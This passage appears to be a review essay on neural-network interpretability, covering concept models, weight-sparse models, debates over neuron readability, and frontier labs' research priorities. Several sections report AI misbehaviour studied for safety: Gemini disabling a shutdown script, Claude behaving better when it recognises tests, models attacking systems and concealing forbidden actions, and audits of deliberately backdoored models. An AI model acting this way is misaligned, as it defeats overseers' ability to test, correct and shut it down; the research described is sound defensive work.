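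Concept models are closer to being useful in such settings. Atlas includes labels for demographic characteristics, so a bank could check whether these contributed to the wording of a credit assessment and remove their contribution. The bank would still have to test the decisions themselves, because information about gender or ethnicity could reach the output through another concept or the residual. A concept model might be better suited to a company that mainly wants to control topics and tone than to one that has to explain why it refused a loan.

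For frontier developers, adoption depends on whether r is small. If compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 1.7 means a lag of about five months, while a factor of 100 means more than three years. Some developers might accept a five-month lag if customers valued the extra control, but most would probably hesitate to fall behind their competitors. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that problem, but it would need to specify which part of the model must be readable. A concept layer on top of an unexplained transformer could satisfy a rule that only required named reasons for each output.

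Developers also risk an unfamiliar design going wrong during an expensive training run. Midway through Steerling-8B's main training, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall, eventually dropping about a quarter below its peak. Madsen and colleagues blame a schedule that masked too many words. When they had tested it on a small model, it looked slightly better than the alternative. Further training repaired the damage, but the same mistake would cost far more when training a frontier model.

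It is also unclear whether the concept layer would stay accurate through the rest of a frontier model's training. Madsen and colleagues stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Frontier developers then reward their models for completing long tasks, which may teach the models strategies that no example contained. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future rewards could depend on which concepts a model uses to decide. The forum post's worry is most serious for such rewards, because a model rewarded for using approved concepts could learn to activate them while the transformer continued to decide on other grounds.

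## What direct study of dense models shows

Developers would have much less reason to accept the drawbacks of weight-sparse models or Steerling-8B if people could already interpret ordinary dense models. For years, most interpretability researchers thought this wasn't possible, largely because so many neurons in dense models seemed polysemantic. Several groups disputed that view in 2026. Their strongest claim is that most neurons in large dense models have one main function that a person can describe.

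### Circuits made of plain neurons

In an ICML paper, Arora and colleagues compared circuits built from MLP neurons with circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Earlier work had found that neurons produced worse circuits. By changing how they searched, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits that were as sparse and as faithful as the SAE ones. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Another task required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

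This weakens the case for training an SAE before tracing a circuit, but it doesn't show that dense models are as readable as weight-sparse ones. Gao and colleagues measured the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models using circuits made of the models' own neurons and channels in both cases, so it holds even if neurons match SAE features. Such a match also wouldn't change Li and Subramani's finding that neuron circuits in dense models vary a great deal from one example of a task to the next.

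### The tangled last layer of InceptionV1

The belief that neurons are too mixed to interpret came from image models, particularly InceptionV1, a classifier that Chris Olah's team studied at OpenAI. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. They attributed this to superposition, which implied that each neuron responded to a nearly arbitrary combination of things.

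In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong. He had worked with Olah on the original research and had believed in superposition himself. He now blames flaws in InceptionV1's architecture, which made its later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools, which made the result look worse than it was.

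Cammarata's main evidence is a retrained network. Since InceptionV1, researchers have found architectural changes that help deep layers learn better, none of them designed for interpretability. He applied such changes while keeping the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix unrelated things, the retrained one should have had to mix them too, because it was no larger.

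He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger networks it split into several neurons for specific cars. Superposition suggests that a smaller network should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

The retrained network shows that the hard-to-read neurons were avoidable, but not what caused them in the original. Cammarata therefore retrained the original architecture too, and followed its least readable neurons as they developed. They spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. He calls this recursive generalisation, and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw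 only the finished neuron might well conclude that it detected two unrelated things. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron simply responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

The essay's strongest challenge to superposition concerns the circuit that introduced the idea. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they concluded that the network stored the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata no longer accepts this interpretation, because he re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind, so the idea shaped years of research with only this one circuit from a real network to support it.

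The two explanations make different, testable predictions. If packing is arbitrary, networks trained from different random starting points should combine different things in their neurons. If neurons grow into neighbouring concepts, the combined concepts should be related in every network, and the link should be visible in copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders rarely have such copies of frontier models, which suggests a practical limit on Cammarata's good news.

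### Ninety percent of what?

Language models matter more for safety, and the older evidence on them looked even worse. Cammarata recalls that in a one-layer model Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a project he started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, by contrast, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

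Cammarata counts poles because neurons in many current language models can have positive or negative activations. Each neuron has two inputs, a gate g and a second value u, and computes

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. Suppose g is 4, which gives a SiLU of about 3.9. The activation is then about +12 if u is 3 and about −12 if u is −3. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so it adds the vector at the positive pole and subtracts it at the negative pole. Each pole can respond to different text, so a neuron with one clear function at each pole might have two unrelated functions overall and still count as two successes in the 90 percent.

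The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron's strong activations occur on text about the Titanic, but its weaker ones include text about other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Cammarata considers these topics related and says the exact score is not important. He treats it as a rough indication of what kind of object a network is. That use is reasonable, but it means "90 percent readable" can't serve as a measurement in a safety argument.

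### Goodfire's tests on one large model

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It measures whether the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, are sparse in practice, whether each has few functions, and whether short descriptions can predict what they do.

To test sparsity, they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the model's experts on each forward pass, and loss rose by 2.9 percent. They call the effect on the model's abilities modest, which is fair, but under the scaling exponent of 0.06 that Madsen and colleagues fitted to small next-token models, training with nearly 40 percent less compute would raise loss by the same amount. Average loss may also understate the damage to reasoning. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably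 those in which the gate and the second input are both negative. Such activations tend to be weak, and so likely to be ablated, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

Tigges and colleagues counted each neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This is a better test than reading lists of the texts that activate a neuron, because the neuron may serve the same purpose in two passages that look unrelated. The method also reveals exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

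AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- Given only the description, a model predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.
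- An agent used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest because a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Wyoming. The writing test is more impressive because the agent had to go beyond the examples it had seen. But it would confirm a correct description of the neuron's main function even if the description missed a rare one.

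All these results hold best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that people can also describe these activations most precisely. Researchers still have reason to keep checking weak activations, because Anthropic found with SoLU that features could be nearly invisible in the activations researchers read and still affect later layers.

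### What a neuron contributes

Goodfire sells interpretability and has an interest in favourable findings about it, so it helps that researchers elsewhere reached similar conclusions. In one such study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone of Anthropic's fellows programme and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic considered a neuron's effect on the output as well as the text that activates it.

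A clear example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, because the two topics are unrelated. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron is active, didn't mention the name.

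In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is evidence against the worry that representations change so much between layers that each layer needs its own dictionary.

Facts are the hardest thing to read from single neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore store more facts than it has neurons, without packing unrelated facts together, by reusing neurons in combination (a thousand neurons make almost half a million pairs).

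Defining a neuron by what it contributes to the model's output makes many neurons look easier to interpret. This definition is right for some purposes but can be wrong for a monitor. An alarm attached to the "John" neuron would go off for Bible study as well as for password cracking. Someone building a monitor still has to know every kind of text that activates the neuron, and that variety is what researchers originally found confusing.

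### The critics

Several well-known researchers rejected the larger conclusions people drew from Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays their objections from MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

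Tigges and colleagues' measurements weakened Potts's objection. Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, so they need not conflict. Similarly, someone could know nine in ten words of a foreign language and still be unable to follow a legal argument in it.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), is the most detailed criticism. The group pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model, and measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they found how many of the most active neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9 percent.

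| Dense family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. At one second per neuron, a person would take more than three days without a break to look at the neurons the largest Gemma model needs for a single token. A specific question may involve far fewer neurons, as the hundred or so for verb agreement suggest, but an investigator who doesn't know what to ask can't narrow the search this way.

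Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when one counts all its active neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8 percent, but they also kept all of a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai included the shared expert and found that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all those neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss.

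An expert's neurons may look specialised because the router, which decides which experts process a token, has already sorted the text for them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not tried this on Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it, and they say the result may not hold there. They have also not yet tested whether 90 percent of poles have one main job. Their evidence is about how much activity a reader would have to explain, so it limits how useful readable neurons are but does not show that the neurons are unreadable.

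testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire's results came from. Interpretability is supposed to warn people about behaviour nobody expected, so its methods have to work on unusual inputs. The post lists several that would be worth trying, including jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests a simple standard, that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's agents did write text that activated neurons unusually strongly, but text written to suit a description is a much friendlier test than text written to defeat it.

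### What becomes of the toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues concluded that researchers could train models without superposition, take ordinary models apart after training, or combine the two. Much of the work on interpretable-by-design models followed the first approach, and work on SAEs followed the second. If Cammarata is right, the mathematics of the toy models is still correct, but researchers were wrong to assume that it explained the neurons they were looking at.

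The basic experiments with toy networks left out relationships between features, which may matter in real networks. Because the features were unrelated, a network without room for all of them could only drop some or let them overlap. It could not replace "hatchback" and "saloon" with "car". When Elhage and colleagues did use correlated features, the network sometimes merged two of them into a single average direction, which resembles the broader concepts in Cammarata's small networks. The theory allowed for both merging and overlap, but overlap between unrelated features guided later work.

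The basic toy network also resembles a residual stream more than a layer of neurons, because its compressed numbers don't pass through a function such as ReLU. Linda Linsefors (2026) draws a similar distinction in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, which takes a position between Cammarata's and the older view. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons. If features overlapped in both places, the false signals would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the compression saved. Linsefors also notes that Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active MLP parts than neurons when they split up a model's weights. One would expect more parts if the neurons had been doing many more jobs than there were neurons.

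However, Elhage and colleagues got polysemantic neurons even when they put ReLU neurons into some of their toy networks, and Korznikov and colleagues got them when they trained a dense layer to imitate a much wider sparse one. Neurons can therefore hold unrelated features if a layer has to reproduce more features than it has room for. The dispute is over how often ordinary training puts a layer in that position.

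Toy models can show what a mechanism would look like if it existed, but researchers then have to look for it in real networks, using tests that could rule it out. The case for superposition in real networks relied heavily on polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, and these neurons have other possible causes. People who study weight-sparse models could make the same mistake. Dense models fail on long nested lists, as the bracket-counting circuit found in a sparse model predicts, but this doesn't prove that they average over brackets, because the failure could have other causes.

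### Detecting, steering and auditing

Readable neurons would be useful for safety even if nobody settled the theory. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this on open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and what the neurons contribute to the output, so the method needs no labelled examples or extra training.

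The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who already has examples of the harm would therefore do better to train a classifier, though neurons could be a stopgap for a newly discovered harm. The researchers also used neurons' output vectors to steer a model towards or away from a behaviour, which worked about as well as trained methods.

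The auditing experiments come closest to the problem of hidden aims. Shone and Dunlap took models that researchers had deliberately given unwanted behaviours and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the models had backdoors, which produce a behaviour only when a trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Still others showed subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours because finetuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had, so descriptions from the original model still applied.

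In these tests, someone had planted the behaviour and the auditor had a clean model for comparison. A frontier developer could make a similar comparison with earlier versions of its own model. But long training on many tasks would change a great many neurons for harmless reasons, and the auditor would have to find the important changes among them. The behaviour might also have formed gradually, leaving no clean version to compare.

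Shone and Dunlap's work on "unlearning" shows that studying a model's neurons can reveal what a behavioural test misses, even when the model wasn't specially built for it. Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous material, in this case about cyberattacks, and researchers usually judge them by whether the model now fails questions on the subject. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The ones that generalised seemed to work rather like a backdoor, which suggests that the hazardous topic itself triggers the failure. A safety case that relied on the test scores would claim that the model lacked a capability when it had only stopped showing it.

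### If Cammarata is right, and if he is wrong

If neurons in dense models are mostly readable, there is less reason to replace those models with ones built for readability. Few developers would use 100 times as much compute to get neurons they could already describe. Weight-sparse models would still have simpler connections, which Cammarata doesn't claim for dense models, so they could remain useful for studying how neurons work together. Testbeds would also remain useful. Researchers would use them less to check whether SAEs find the right units and more to check whether a proposed circuit is correct, because a good description of every neuron doesn't show which of them produced an answer.

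Findings from sparse models would more plausibly transfer to dense models if neurons in both correspond to sensible concepts. Researchers could then look for a "quote type" neuron in each model and compare them directly, perhaps without a trained bridge. They would still have to show that the neurons have the same role.

Architecture would affect readability even when nobody intended it to. The changes that cleaned up InceptionV1's last layer were meant to help networks learn better, which is close to Ruthenis's hope for a constraint that improves both capability and readability. But developers could also lose readability by accident when they adopt a new design. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the frontier laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to the laboratories' unpublished architectures. Laboratories could measure how readable each new design is before committing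 to it, much as they now measure its loss.

If Cammarata is wrong, it is most likely because descriptions fit a neuron's strong activations while important information is carried by weak activations or combinations of neurons. Investigators would then have convincing labels for nearly everything but miss the important information. Interpretable-by-design models would regain much of their appeal, because their designers can limit how many neurons or connections carry information. Sparse models would also be useful for studying how misleading neuron descriptions can be.

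He could also be right about most neurons but wrong about the ones that matter most for safety. In a model with a million neurons, 2 to 4 percent is 20,000 to 40,000 neurons, easily enough to produce a rare behaviour.

### From neurons to reasoning

A complete description of every neuron would still leave attention and the residual stream unexplained. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

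There is a larger gap between describing a model's parts and explaining its reasoning. The route from city to state to capital has two steps, and the researchers knew both in advance. Suppose instead that a model spends several hours on a programming task and leaves a serious bug out of its final report. Neurons for "bug", "deadline" and "summary" might all be active and accurately described, but they would be active whether the model had judged the bug unimportant, forgotten it or decided to conceal it. To tell which had happened, an investigator would have to trace how the model used the information over thousands of tokens.

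This is becoming more urgent because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. testingthewaters's standard could be applied directly to such a model. One team would receive the transcript of an unfinished task, another would receive the same transcript plus descriptions of the active neurons, and both would predict what the model does next. If the second team did no better, the model's reasoning would still be hidden even though its neurons were readable.

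## What frontier laboratories have chosen to study

Researchers at frontier laboratories can experiment on models that outsiders never see, and they know which methods have already failed on those models, so what they choose to study is some evidence about what works. During 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from trying to understand networks completely and turned to quicker work on the models their companies deploy. Complete understanding is the goal behind much of the work on weight-sparse models.

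The laboratories' research choices are weak evidence against interpretable-by-design models. A team that expects powerful AI soon will pass over a good idea that needs ten years, and companies have commercial reasons to prefer methods that work on their own products. Anthropic, for example, has planned to apply interpretability commercially in industries that need explanations for decisions. DeepMind's team, however, denies that it is trying to prove itself useful to Google, and notes that several researchers outside the companies had argued for a similar approach.

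The teams also influence one another. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) takes its main example from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic and thanks Lindsey for comments on a draft. Lindsey and DeepMind's Neel Nanda both commented on a draft of Leo Gao's defence of the older goal. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability complained that one approach had dominated the field for years, and blamed a culture of "genius worship". If fashion did attract researchers to reverse-engineering, it could also be the reason they are now leaving it.

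### DeepMind's demand for measurable tasks

DeepMind's team gave up on completely reverse-engineering models because it was disappointed by the progress and current models had become much more interesting to study. It now starts from problems that could decide whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, turns out well. One such problem is how to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Since nobody can experiment on future models, the team picks a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model that should track progress on the real problem. In one proxy task, researchers plant a hidden goal in a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it.

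The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to zero, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's group compared the model's activations on prompts that implied a test with its activations on prompts that implied a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it took the tests. The misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent. The best version of this method used a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda said the field's long effort at near-complete understanding had been no use here. He also said the work had only recently become possible, because earlier models did not show the behaviour clearly enough.

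DeepMind's team drew a similar lesson from its own work on SAEs. It spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations, but learned more about whether they were useful once it tested them on tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were good for suggesting things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

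Sometimes the team could investigate a model's behavior without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

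The team says only that interpretable-by-design models have made some progress but that there are "no signs" they will become efficient enough for frontier use. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues say about their own method, and it is an objection only to replacing dense models. For using interpretable models as testbeds or to find hypotheses, it matters more that the team holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard. It does so because researchers can too easily spend months on quirks that will not generalise.

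Some work on sparse models could meet part of that standard. The team accepts that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for instance by using a proposed mechanism to design inputs that should make a model fail. Gao and colleagues did this with their bracket-counting circuit, and the dense models also failed on long lists. They would still have to explain why a result about counting brackets matters for AGI safety.

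Proxy tasks have their own weaknesses. The team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that researchers who open up a model take on extra work and then have to compete with methods that skip it. The work that survives is whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a problem for weight-sparse models, which would lose nearly every such comparison today. But their supporters still need a way to find out if they are wrong, and the promise of eventual understanding doesn't provide one.

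### Gao's debugger

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared four days after DeepMind's announcement. When one reader welcomed OpenAI and DeepMind taking complementary approaches, Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse paper, replied that the post was a personal opinion and did not necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team. The post therefore shows what Gao thought worth doing next, not what a company had decided to fund.

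Gao compares current methods to finding a bug with print statements, which display a few values as a program runs. Each run gives a little information, and the pieces can add up to a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect it, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a network's mechanisms would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might share its developers' aims, or it might be scheming, meaning that it only pretends to share them.

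DeepMind's shutdown experiment shows that reading what a model writes is sometimes enough to explain its behaviour, though it helped that Gemini wrote down what was confusing it. The Sonnet result is a better case for inspecting a model's internals. DeepMind's team points out that the subtracted vector might have contained ideas related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8 percent, though they doubt it did. Someone who knew how the model used that vector could tell whether they are right.

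Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. A developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Gao compares working without that understanding to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away.

DeepMind's team doubts that long-term research without clear milestones gets far. Gao replies that attempts at full understanding have good feedback, as in the dispute with Wentworth, where the argument was also about how much a researcher learns from each attempt. Gao suggests two kinds of measurement:

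- Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones simulated from its description, and see how much worse the model performs.
- They can test a circuit by causal scrubbing or something stricter.

Goodfire's simulated neuron activations did fairly well on a test of the first kind within a year. The field can evidently make progress on this measure, although here it came from an ordinary model.

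Every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures anyone has thought of. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve before it needs better measures, but while scores stay at zero, researchers can't use them to tell whether a method is improving. They have to use weaker measures in the meantime, and Drori's circuits passed some of those while following the wrong rule. Gao also sees an incentive problem, because a circuit that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than the last one.

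As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's work with a well-known 2022 circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, so over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLPs. His team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is awkward because his team trained a new model to be readable, while the earlier researchers had to work with GPT-2 as it was. He also says that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

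Gao's next target is an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018. Studying it should reveal recurring motifs, which researchers could use to make the method efficient enough for an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. Weight-sparse training itself therefore doesn't have to scale to frontier models. It has to rely on few assumptions about what researchers will find, so that they can build better assumptions into later methods. Gao also suggests making only part of a network sparse, and using a method called gradient routing to confine a behaviour to that part.

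### Objections to full understanding

The commenter on Gao's post who thought no human could hold all the detail in an AI also doubted the easier goal of answering any specific question. Being certain that a model isn't concealing something requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that would change the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but had become less optimistic because networks compensate when researchers remove a part, and because some attention heads suppress the answer that other heads promote. The commenter also asked why work that settles for approximate answers should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

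Much of the dispute is about emphasis. The same commenter liked most of the ambitious research programmes, wanted the field to pursue them and thought many would be more likely to apply to future systems. DeepMind's team likewise calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it should continue.

Another commenter gave a reason to continue that depends less on certainty. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and use it to choose or train better models. Each use favours models that misbehave without producing the signal, so the method becomes less useful the more developers use it. Someone who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct the cause instead, and might notice if the model began to hide the behaviour. This advantage is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it with a weight-sparse model. The published circuits from these models concern quotation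 marks, brackets and variable types.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team did more than any other to popularise the goal of fully explaining how neural networks work, so its change of direction carries some weight. In December 2026, Lindsey explained that over the previous year the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, that is, by about mid-2028. Fully explaining a model had proved difficult, but most of the reasons he gives for the shift concern Anthropic's current needs.

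Developers have relied on reading what models write while they work, but this reveals less about a model like Claude Mythos 5.2, which can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, a team that can read internal activations even roughly will become much more valuable.

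The other need is to explain incidents in which Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey's team has put a lot of effort into such investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

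Anthropic now favours methods that apply to the models it already has. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study together. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. AI agents with the method also did better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

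Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this training directly rewards a description for being true, though they used other methods to check the audit's findings. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that a reader can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may invent thoughts the original model never had. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind support monitors Anthropic already runs, but says the tools are not reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

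A readable model would be good for testing these descriptions, because researchers could compare them with what the neurons were doing. However, the describing model starts as a copy of the one it describes, and current readable models are too limited to write sensible descriptions. The small language model that Korznikov and colleagues built as a testbed can only write children's stories, and Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models can only complete Python code. This experiment is therefore a practical reason to want a readable model closer to Gao's interpretable GPT-3.

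The team still does basic science. Lindsey says it continues to study model cognition, at several levels of abstraction, and how models generalise from their training. Anthropic's page about the team lists recent work on a "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts missing from its output, and on how models represent emotions. This research into how a frontier model works doesn't require an inventory of every part. A team whose employer owns Claude has an obvious reason to study Claude, so its choice is weaker evidence of what a university group without access to frontier models should do.

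### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire proposes a middle course between examining finished models and building interpretable ones. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, sets out a plan to guide the training of ordinary models by controlling what they learn from each example. Unlike Steerling-8B, these models would not need a layer of named concepts. The essay rejects writing human rules into a network and favors methods that improve with more compute.

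Its example is a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would make the model better at arithmetic but also teach it to talk like a pirate. The researchers split the training update into parts that correspond to SAE features, each with a label in plain language. They could then keep the changes related to arithmetic and reject those related to pirates. A language model with a written set of principles might make this choice for every example instead of a person.

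Deleting the part of each update that teaches the pirate style doesn't work, because the model learns it another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this. In work on reducing false statements, its researchers based rewards on a probe run on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter. The probe could still detect false statements in the trained model. This is encouraging evidence about one behaviour, and it partly answers the worry that models will learn to fool any detector used to train them.

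Intentional design would also let researchers judge interpretability by whether training produces the intended result, rather than by reconstruction error or a list of readable circuits. Developers could start with broad traits such as caution or wordiness and work towards subtler ones without first understanding the whole model. But a clever training method could produce good results even if the labels were wrong. The pirate example relies on SAE features, which have well-known faults, although Cammarata's neuron studies might give Goodfire better units to work with.

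If developers use interpretability to train a model, interpretability loses some of its value as an independent check on that model. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. This works only if the two sets miss different things. Researchers could use weight-sparse models to find out, by training one to stop a behavior and then examining the circuit to see whether the behavior is gone or both sets merely fail to detect it.

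### If powerful AI comes soon

The argument from time is that slow research on small models may produce results only after the systems it was meant to make safe have been built. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough that it particularly valued work that would produce results in that period. As of December 2026, that leaves one to four years. One of Gao's supporters suggested calling a research programme promising if it could produce something useful after ten years of effort (the end of 2036, counting from now), perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

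The strength of the argument depends on how readable models are used. Testbeds are quick to build and have already exposed faults in SAEs, so they are useful even on a short deadline. A single finding can immediately suggest a test for dense models, as the bracket circuit did, but cataloguing motifs from a readable GPT-3 would take much longer. Replacing frontier models with weight-sparse ones before a short deadline would be infeasible.

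AI could do much of the research itself. Cammarata wants experiments on networks "at agentic scale", and AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons. Suppose a programme needs ten years of work at today's pace, and after two years AI makes all of the remaining work five times faster. It finishes after

2 + 8/5 = 3.6 years

or around the middle of 2030, just inside DeepMind's period. If AI speeds up only half of the remaining work, the programme takes

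2 + 4/5 + 4 = 6.8 years

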